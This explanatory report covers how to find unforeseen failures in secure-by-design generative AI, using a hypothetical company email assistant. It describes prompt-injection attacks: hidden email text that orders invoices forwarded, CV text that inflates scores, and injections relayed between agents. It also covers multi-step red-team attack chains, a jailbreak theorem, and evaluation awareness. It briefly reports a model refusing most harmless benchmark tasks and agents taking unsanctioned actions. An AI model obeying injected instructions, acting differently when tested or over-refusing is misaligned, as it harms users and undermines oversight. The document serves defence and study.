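# Finding Unforeseen Failures in Generative AI Systems Built to Be Secure by Design

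## What secure by design asks for and what it leaves open

Secure by design means that developers build security into a product from its first design and attend to it for as long as anyone uses the product. Software companies often build the product first and add protections after release instead. Cyber security agencies developed the approach for ordinary software, and since 2023 they have applied it to artificial intelligence, including generative AI, which produces text, images or code from patterns in large bodies of data. A company can follow the agencies' advice carefully and still meet failures that nobody on the project had written down.

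A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. An unforeseen risk is a failure mode that the people responsible had not listed when they released the system, or whose trigger or frequency they had misjudged. Those responsible may include the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or process, often without having trained anything itself. Many deployers rent a model and reach it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. They can see the model's answers but little of how it produced them.

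### The parts of an email assistant

A firm of a few hundred people might build an assistant that summarises its staff's email and sends replies. The assistant uses a language model that the model's developer trained and runs on its own servers. The developer controls what went into the training, which requests the model refuses and when a new version replaces the old one. The firm writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, and places them ahead of every request. They tell the model to summarise in three sentences, reply politely and never discuss salaries, and the firm can change them in a minute.

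The next part is the retrieved documents, in this case emails with their attachments and earlier threads, which ordinary software fetches and puts in front of the model. Staff write some of them, but customers, suppliers and anyone else with an employee's address write the rest, so the firm has little control over this part. The tools turn the model's output into actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. An email provider may run them, but the firm sets their permissions. The last part is the filters, which are separate programs that check text on its way in or out and might, for example, stop a reply that contains a bank account number. The developer and the firm may each run their own, and neither necessarily knows the other's rules.

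The tools make this assistant an agent, a system in which a model takes actions over several steps. They also make a weakness in how the parts fit together more serious. The model receives the firm's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, with no reliable mark of which part carries authority. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a stranger could email the firm with a line in white type that tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, describes a similar attack in which phishing emails carry prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

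A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an employee might get a model to write a threatening letter to a debtor by asking for it as a scene in a novel.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail, in the role of an attacker or an ordinary user, to find its weaknesses. A red team for the email assistant would send it hostile messages. The team would also send edge cases, which are unusual but legitimate inputs, such as a thread in two languages or a resignation letter written as a joke.

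### What the guidelines and the standard require

The founding text on secure by design for AI is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 21 partner agencies published on 27 November 2023. In the NCSC's announcement, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W called secure by design the key principle behind the guidelines. She said they are aimed mainly at providers that use a hosted model or an external API, as the email firm does. The agencies define a provider as any body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so the firm is a provider even though it did not train the model. CISA added that the guidelines apply to all types of AI systems, not only the most advanced models.

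The guidance takes three priorities from the general secure by design principles: taking ownership of customers' security, being radically open about it, and making it a top concern for leadership. The rest of the guidance is organized by four phases of a system's life.

In secure design, the provider checks that AI suits the task, models the threats and restricts what the system may do. Secure development covers the supply chain and documenting data, models and prompts, including their potential failure modes. Secure deployment covers infrastructure, incident plans and the conditions for release. In secure operation, the provider monitors the system, handles updates and shares lessons. For the email firm, the design phase might settle whether the assistant may send mail or only draft it, which matters more than most later decisions.

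The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned much of the same material into numbered provisions in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), formally EN 304 223. The standard sets out 13 principles and adds a fifth phase for the end of a system's life. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It assigns duties to "Developers" and to "System Operators", who are roughly the deployers. A firm that adapts a model or builds a system around one can hold both roles. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, a distinction that makes a large difference in the provisions most important for finding failures.

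Both texts rely on threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. For AI, a threat model has to include methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

| Matter | NCSC and CISA recommend | ETSI: "shall" | ETSI: "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Assess threats, including the effects on users, organisations and society if an AI component behaves unexpectedly; document the decisions | Analyse threats and manage security risks; repeat the process for new or changed settings; developers tell operators of threats they cannot resolve | Review the threat model regularly; cover AI-specific attacks |
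| Testing before release | Release only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, such as benchmarking and red teaming | Developers test what they release; operators test before deployment, with developers' support; both re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Developers share their findings with operators and test a major update like a new version |
| Independent testers | No provision for them before release; give security researchers consent to look for and report vulnerabilities | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Use independent security testers with skills relevant to the system |
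| Monitoring | Measure outputs and performance for sudden and gradual changes; log inputs, within privacy rules | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs; both parties watch for changes in behaviour that could affect security |

An operator that keeps logs but never analyses them still meets the binding part of the monitoring principle. So does one that tests only with its own staff, though separate laws may set requirements for external testers (people or bodies outside the organisation that built or deployed the system). The email firm also depends on its developer's goodwill for test results, which it could use to decide where to aim its own tests. ETSI requires the developer to pass on the threats it could not resolve, but only recommends that it share those results.

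Neither text specifies how much testing is enough. The phrase "appropriate and effective" leaves that to the provider, and nobody has to estimate coverage, the share of a system's possible failure modes that a testing method would reveal. An exact figure would be too much to ask, given the mathematical limits on what testing can establish. Still, two firms could both report having red-teamed their assistants even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent three months.

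NCSC and CISA also leave tests of safety and fairness out of their guidelines, though they presume that providers will run them. ETSI's standard covers only cyber security. This boundary is not strict, since ETSI requires systems to withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and the 2023 threat assessment includes components that misbehave without an attacker. But if the assistant summarises complaints from non-native speakers less accurately than other complaints, the firm could pass every security evaluation in the guidelines or the standard without finding out.

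NCSC, CISA and ETSI all expected failures to remain. NCSC and CISA want incident plans to reflect the "inevitability" of security incidents, and they ask providers to be clear with users about known limitations and potential failure modes. ETSI makes guidance on limitations and failure modes a requirement, and notes that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. The risk left after design measures and testing is usually called residual risk. However, the firm can warn its staff only about failures that somebody has already thought of.

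### Newer official advice on agents

NCSC and CISA promised to review the 2023 guidelines regularly, but no revised edition seems to have appeared by December 2026. The agencies put their newer advice into separate documents, most of them about agents. The most comprehensive is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May.

In it, ASD's ACSC and the partner agencies apply the secure by design methods to agents and make them stricter. They advise organisations to build threat models from current catalogues of attacks on agents, run red-team exercises, and test agents before production in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems. They also call for regular third-party reviews of designs that give agents wide privileges, and for monitoring of all an agent's operations, including internal processes as well as inputs and outputs. The agencies give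 an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of an overly broad permission. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an assistant that reads a whole company's mail seems unlikely to meet that condition.

The agencies write that existing evaluations of agents capture only part of the conditions of real use and may give different results after small changes of wording, and that the resulting gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. When a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, a clean test result is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The agencies conclude that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. In the email firm, that could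 mean having a person approve each reply to an outsider, which would use up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

The NCSC followed with advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions. It described the advice as a stopgap until formal guidance was ready. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations to threat-model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services, and not to rely solely on the safeguards inside the model. The email firm would therefore need to rely more on the parts it controls, especially permissions. The NCSC also wanted organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reported. The same article covered a new accreditation from CREST, a non-profit body, for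 companies that security-test generative AI, which may help deployers identify competent outside testers.

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, together with CISA and the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, lists preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting among their subjects. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, points out that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and added only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". He also reads their definition of an incident as excluding actions caused by prompt injection. If he is right, the definition does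 not cover the assistant that forwards ten invoices on a stranger's instruction, which is probably the incident an email firm has most reason to prepare for.

In February, NIST's cyber security centre had issued a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, called the government's efforts as a whole "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

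### Four kinds of surprise

Even if the email firm has followed the guidance in all these documents, it can be surprised in four ways, which need different remedies. The figures below are invented.

One remaining gap is a hazard nobody listed. For example, a supplier writes that its prices will rise by eight per cent in March and asks for confirmation, and the assistant politely confirms. There was no attacker, every permission was in order and the messages contained nothing a filter should catch, yet the firm may have agreed to the increase. A threat model starts from somebody who means harm, so a list of hazards drawn from it is unlikely to include a polite answer to an honest letter. Testers might have found the failure by accident, but they would also have had to notice that something was wrong with a well-written email.

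In other cases the hazard is on the list but its trigger is unknown. The firm's threat model includes "assistant sends confidential material outside the company". The red team tried fifty emails with hidden instructions, and the firm built a filter against them. Then an employee asks the assistant to answer a long thread to which a colleague had added an outside consultant at the fourteenth message. The assistant replies to everyone and quotes a salary table from the third message. The firm had anticipated this harm but guarded against a different cause. A wider search through the inputs that can lead to a listed harm might have found this trigger, while adding more hazards to the list would not have helped much.

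A known failure can also be more common than the firm believed. During testing, one summary in 2,000 turned a refusal into an acceptance. At 10,000 summaries a day, the firm expected about five such errors and decided that staff would catch them. But the test emails were short and tidy, and real threads are full of nested quotations. In use, one summary in 100 has the error, or 100 a day.

A model can answer the same input differently each time, so a single email may yield nine correct summaries and then a wrong one. The elicitation probability is the chance that a model shows a specified unwanted behaviour when it answers a given input once. The failure rate in a test is the average of these probabilities over the test emails, and it applies to real use only to the extent that real emails resemble the test emails. Monitoring would reveal the true rate fairly quickly, provided that someone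 compares the summaries with the original emails.

Finally, some failures happen after one person gives a warning and another overrules it. For example, a tester reports before launch that the assistant's account can send from every mailbox in the firm. The project lead replies that narrowing the permission would take three weeks and the launch date is fixed. Two months later, a supplier receives an instruction in the finance director's name that the director never saw. To the supplier and most of the staff, this looks like an unforeseen risk, but strictly it was not, because the tester had described the failure and how it would happen.

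More searching would not have helped in that case, because the search had already found the hazard. The ETSI standard lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk, so a firm can overrule a warning and remain compliant. NCSC and CISA recommend organisational safeguards against this, namely leadership that treats security as a top priority and a written record of decisions about threats. The record also matters after an incident, because without it the firm may be unable to tell whether it missed the hazard or accepted it.

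## Why neither design nor testing can cover every failure

Better management could have stopped the assistant from writing to a supplier in the finance director's name. But even a well-managed firm would still face unlisted hazards, unknown triggers and misjudged rates, because careful design and long testing can establish only so much about a language model. The arguments for those limits rest on different assumptions, and some prove less than people often claim.

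### More prompts than anyone can try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of an English sentence. A machine testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 of them. For a 2,000-token prompt, such as an email thread, there are 10^10,000 possibilities.

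The number of possible prompts doesn't prove much by itself, because nearly all of them are gibberish that no employee or attacker would send, and ordinary programs have huge input spaces too. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Nobody tries them all, because a programmer can read the code, see that it treats nearly every pair the same way, and test a few edge cases.

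Nobody can reliably sort a language model's inputs into groups that the model will treat alike. It may treat two emails differently even though they mean the same thing to a person, and a tester can't predict this from the model's parameters. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, count this opacity among the main differences between AI and traditional software, though they note that closed-source programs can be opaque too. They add that when a failure appears only in rare situations, it is often unclear how to find it. The argument that testing can't cover every failure therefore depends on how little anyone understands of a model's internal workings. Better tools for inspecting models would weaken it, even though the number of possible prompts would stay the same.

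### No boundary between instructions and data

The email firm might hope to remove a large group of failures by making the model ignore any instruction that arrives in an email. Web developers had a similar problem with SQL, the language many websites use to query their databases. In a SQL injection, an attacker types SQL code into a form field, such as the one for a name, and the website pastes it into a command that the database executes. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command.

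In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, both the request and the hidden text affect the prediction. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right source, mark the sections that contain data, or screen for suspicious phrases. David C sees all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He is particularly wary of lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

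He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Training can make successful attacks much rarer. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injection attacks against groups of agents doing office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With no protection beyond the model's own training, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against agents using GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against agents using GPT-5.5. They warn against reading the zero as immunity, because the benchmark may lack strong enough attacks, and they cite a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every frontier model entered.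 A benchmark score can't guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as a parameterised query can for SQL injection.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

There is also a mathematical result, which people often quote in a stronger form than its proof supports. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

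P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem has three conditions:

- α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad part rare without removing it.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. If someone keeps drawing sentences from the bad part, each new sentence remains more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average of more than β in the logarithm, however long the text has become.
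- The bad part stays bad. Its average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.

Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε. A prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works by changing the weights in the mixture. A sentence typical of the bad part is evidence that the text comes from that part, so the model's predictions shift towards it. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about e^β, so the bad part soon dominates even if its starting weight α is tiny.

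Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 from experiments with Meta's LLaMA models. With log 1/α = 18, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. If β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so a prompt of five sentences is enough to bring out the bad behavior. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Standing instructions at the start help more, because the prompt length that the theorem guarantees is enough then grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. This version of the theorem needs extra conditions.

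Researchers tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the true bad part of a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and fed sentences it generated to the original. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted. A standard set of protective instructions delayed this by about one sentence.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), cites Wolf and colleagues' result as showing that a long enough prompt exists for any output with a non-zero probability. Wolf and colleagues' abstract can be read that way, though it limits the claim to their framework. But their proof covers the average score of the next sentence, and only for behaviours that meet all three conditions. Language models typically give at least a tiny probability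 to almost any string of text, so the looser claim would cover practically everything a model could write.

Wolf and colleagues leave to future work whether real models divide into parts in this way. Their theorem also concerns a fixed model and a person free to write any prompt, so it does not account for the email firm's filters, length limits and permissions. It does not give the rate at which ordinary employees would encounter the bad behaviour, either. The theorem gives deployers a good reason not to treat safety training as a barrier, but it is a poor basis for estimating risk.

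### What a clean test run can establish

To estimate a failure rate, the firm has to sample. Suppose the assistant fails on a fraction p of queries. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three.

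| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. A clean run of 1,000 tests can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails 3,000 times a day. The email firm, with 10,000 summaries a day, would have to check 300 days of summaries and find every one correct to bring the bound down to one in a million. Some researchers try to avoid needing so many checks by extrapolating to rarer failures from smaller samples.

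GPT-5.5, for example, had no failures in 949 tests. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.32%. Peters-Gill and colleagues give 0.4% because they use a two-sided interval.

Even that figure is probably too low, since the rule assumes the tests are independent. The 949 attacks combine 97 user tasks with 35 attack goals, and a model that resists a goal during one task will probably resist it during the next. In an extreme case, the email firm might write 1,000 test emails from ten templates, and the assistant might treat all emails from one template alike. The firm would then, in effect, have run ten tests, and the exact bound would be 26%.

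The tests also have to be a random sample of real use. The firm tested on short, tidy emails instead, and the failure rate in service was 20 times as high. Models may also behave differently on a benchmark than in real use. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. The sampling argument doesn't hold against attackers. An attacker looks for an input that works and then sends it as often as they like, so a failure that occurs in one in a billion ordinary emails can occur in every email the attacker sends.

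Testing also depends on a grader, human or automated, to recognise failures. If the grader catches only a fraction s of them, a run with no reported failures limits s × p, and the bound on p becomes 3/(s × n). If the grader catches one failure in five, the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and the test puts no bound on how often it happens. The polite confirmation of a price rise could be a failure of this kind.

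According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models grade simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in medicine or cyber security, where the team needed human experts. They add that safety benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, so a new kind of harm has no test yet. Graders can also count failed attacks as successes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a benchmark that did this when an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, because the quotation matched the text that the scoring program was looking for.

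### Failures that no single part contains

A firm could test the model, the tools and the filters separately and still miss a failure that involves several of them. Suppose an assistant can read internal mail and create calendar invitations for outsiders. Each function may pass its own tests, but when someone asks for an invitation with "some background", the assistant puts a confidential email thread in the description. Sinha and colleagues note that individually safe components can be vulnerable together because of how they interact, and that people can also build a secure system from insecure components with proper controls.

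Attackers use such combinations on purpose. In one operation, the Microsoft team injected prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. A second injection made the model write a script that called those functions, and running the script leaked private user data. Each step depended on the previous one's output, so testing any single step alone would have missed the attack.

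Replacing the model in an update can also create failures, because the new version may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one couldn't interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. A small model may be safe from these attacks because it can't decode the instructions, while a larger model can. The researchers also found that larger versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 were better at following instructions, which is useful to customers and may be useful to attackers too.

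The attack figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues fit this pattern. Without extra protection, 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 24.6% against the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weaker model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for the stronger one, so it probably often failed at the attackers' tasks too. A firm that upgraded from Flash Lite to Pro would get a much better assistant and nearly twelve times as many successful attacks. GPT-5.5 shows that greater capability doesn't always have this effect, but whether or not it does, a firm can't use a clean test run on the old version to put a limit on the new version's failure rate.

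### Limiting what a failure can do

A designer can accept all of these arguments and reply that limiting the damage from a failure doesn't require predicting it. A fuse works even if nobody knows which appliance will short-circuit. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model will produce arbitrary output whenever it receives untrusted input. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, instead of relying only on keeping malicious text out.

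The simplest measure is least privilege, which gives a component only the permissions it needs. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger can't search the firm's mailboxes, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. It could still summarise the message and perhaps draft a reply. The rule would stop the theft of the ten invoices, whatever wording the attacker used, but it would also prevent much of the work the firm bought the assistant to do.

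Isolation cuts a component off from systems and networks it doesn't need, but any channel that has to stay open remains a weak point. An email assistant, for example, has to be able to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still cause sensitive data to be sent out in a plausible message.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

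Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a more ambitious design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern Willison described in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. CaMeL provides, from outside the model, a separation similar to the one parameterised queries provide for databases. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a later extension, explains how the parts work together. Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to send Julie the total from the latest supplier invoice.

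1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the latest invoice, extract the total, send the total to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program has to extract something from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model that has no tools.
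3. The quarantined model returns a value, such as 4,200 euros. The interpreter stores it with a label recording where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never reads it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without the right to read it.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward ten other invoices, the quarantined model may well return nonsense instead of the total. But the program has no step that forwards invoices, and nothing in the email can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions the program can contain. It holds even for attacks nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing can guarantee.

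### The cost in completed tasks

The planning model has to write its program before it reads any data, which makes the assistant less useful. If an email says the invoice is in a shared folder, an ordinary agent looks there, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already contains that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most task failures. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

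Other measurements are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of the released CaMeL code on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw defence. CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks in *Kairos* (2026), which presents another rival defence. Developers of a competing defence have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and the SecureClaw comparison required adapters to run CaMeL. However, Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, is also an author of *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that ranking defences by their reported drawbacks and gains would be uninformative because the figures come from different workloads. The safest reading is that CaMeL substantially reduces task completion,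 by an amount that depends on the task and the model and seems to shrink as planning models improve.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder still to protect without losing performance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planning model writes out in advance what to do for many possible states of the screen. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task and needed only one success, but 28% with a single attempt.

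### Failures outside the guarantee

CaMeL protects the list of possible actions better than it protects the data the actions use. In the recruiter's system, for example, the program might score the CV and send an invitation if the score is above 8. Hidden text in the CV can't add a new action, but it may cause the quarantined model to return a 9. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering, since the attacker chooses among branches that the plan already contains. They demonstrated it with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, which led the agent to click through to the attacker's website. Their extra checks, such as having a second model verify the click, did not reliably stop such attacks.

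Policies on data can block more attacks, but they can also prevent the system from completing tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the MiMo-v2.5 model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The researchers also found a case where the planning model itself created a way around the design. A user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, with an option for each tool. With no policies to check the calls, whoever had written the file could control the agent.

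In a related case, a user asks the agent to make the payment described in a document that an attacker has changed. A label can't determine whether the user would have wanted to trust that document. CaMeL's designers place this case outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues found similar leftover cases in four independent systems and see them as a limit on what information tracking can achieve.

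Combining agents also creates a gap, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got data on job applicants from a database agent and told a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept the planted text away from their planning models. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

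They also prove that the problem is general for agents in a hierarchy. If agents can pass on what their tools return, and any tool returns untrusted data, then for some user request, that data can alter another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered task success by another 3.2 points. The code also inherits a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labelled "trusted" when it depends on untrusted data. The guarantee assumes a correct interpreter, so firms would have to test the interpreter too.

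Other 2026 successors to CaMeL aim to recover the agent's ability to complete tasks. CaMeL checks policies only at each tool call, while *CaMeLoT* also checks the plan before it runs. Garby and colleagues report that their RANDORI system has near-perfect security and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. *Kairos* reports that, on the open-ended tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark, an agent with its defence completed 51.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% without the defence. The defence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%, but this rose to 8.8% when attackers adapted their injections to it.

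These are mostly the developers' own figures, and results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on its own tasks and on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The best of them, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

None of these designs would have stopped the assistant from confirming the supplier's price rise, which involved no attacker and no forbidden action. A rule that the assistant may only draft replies would have given someone a chance to catch the mistake, but the firm would have needed to realise that sending a reply can commit it to something. Designs that limit consequences therefore still require some foresight about what the system's actions could do, though not about what might trigger them. The email agent in the benchmark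 by Peters-Gill and colleagues has nine tools, few enough for a person to consider in an afternoon what harm each could do.

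## Finding failures on paper through hazard analysis

Considering what harm each of an agent's tools could do is a rough form of hazard analysis. Engineers in aviation, car making and other dangerous industries use more systematic methods, some of which date from the 1940s. These methods work from a description of the system, so a firm can use them before it has built anything to test. The analysis can start from past attacks on others, the parts of the system, or the outcomes the firm can't accept, and the starting point strongly influences what the analysts find.

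### Catalogues of known attacks

Security teams usually begin a threat model with a public catalogue. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains one called ATLAS, which describes the techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes lists of threats to generative AI and to agents. OWASP's *AI security testing* covers prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, unauthorised tool calls and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and acts on in later sessions.

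A catalogue entry helps little until a team works out where it applies in its own system. OWASP advises teams to first list every tool and data source, the boundaries where trust changes, and every route through which outside text can enter. In the email firm, those routes include message bodies, attachments, quoted threads and the results of mailbox searches. The team would then try prompt injection several times through each route, because the model may answer differently each time.

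OWASP also recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the software that checks permissions, to confirm that the limits don't exist only in the system prompt. Testers should report each untested category as a finding, which would help readers distinguish an afternoon of red teaming from a three-month effort.

Most of the threats in OWASP's advice involve an attacker, though it also covers some failures that don't, such as tool errors and deleted documents that remain in a search index. Even in OWASP's example of a chatbot that quotes a possibly binding price, a user has manipulated the chatbot, so the example doesn't cover the supplier's honest request to confirm a price rise.

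### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from what each part of a system has to do. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the steps. Analysts list the functions and ask how each could fail: completely, partly, by doing too much, or by doing something unintended. For every failure mode they record the effect, the cause and the control that might detect it. They score severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a Risk Priority Number:

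RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

For the summary that turns a refusal into an acceptance, the firm might choose scores of 7, 3 and 8, which give an RPN of 168. If monitoring then showed the error to be 20 times as common as estimated from the tests, the occurrence score might rise to 6 and the RPN to 336. But multiplying the scores can mislead. A payroll leak scored 10, 2 and 4 has the same RPN of 80 as a clumsy greeting scored 2, 10 and 4, though few managers would treat the two as equally urgent.

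*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. The causes of failure it lists include changes in the documents a system retrieves, tool timeouts, unclear rules about whom to alert, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). A deployer can look for all of these without access to the model's internals.

### Working through STPA for the email assistant

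Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component works as designed and the harm comes from how the components interact. Analysts look at who can give which commands and what information they base them on. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the work into four stages. The email firm might go through them as follows, though the details are invented for this example.

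The first stage is to identify losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest listing everyone the system affects, noting what each person values, and turning each value into a loss. Staff value privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. Managers want to decide what the firm buys, so another is an obligation that nobody wanted. Suppliers and customers want prompt answers, so a third is business lost because messages go unanswered.

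The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions:

- H1: An outgoing message contains something its recipient has no right to see.
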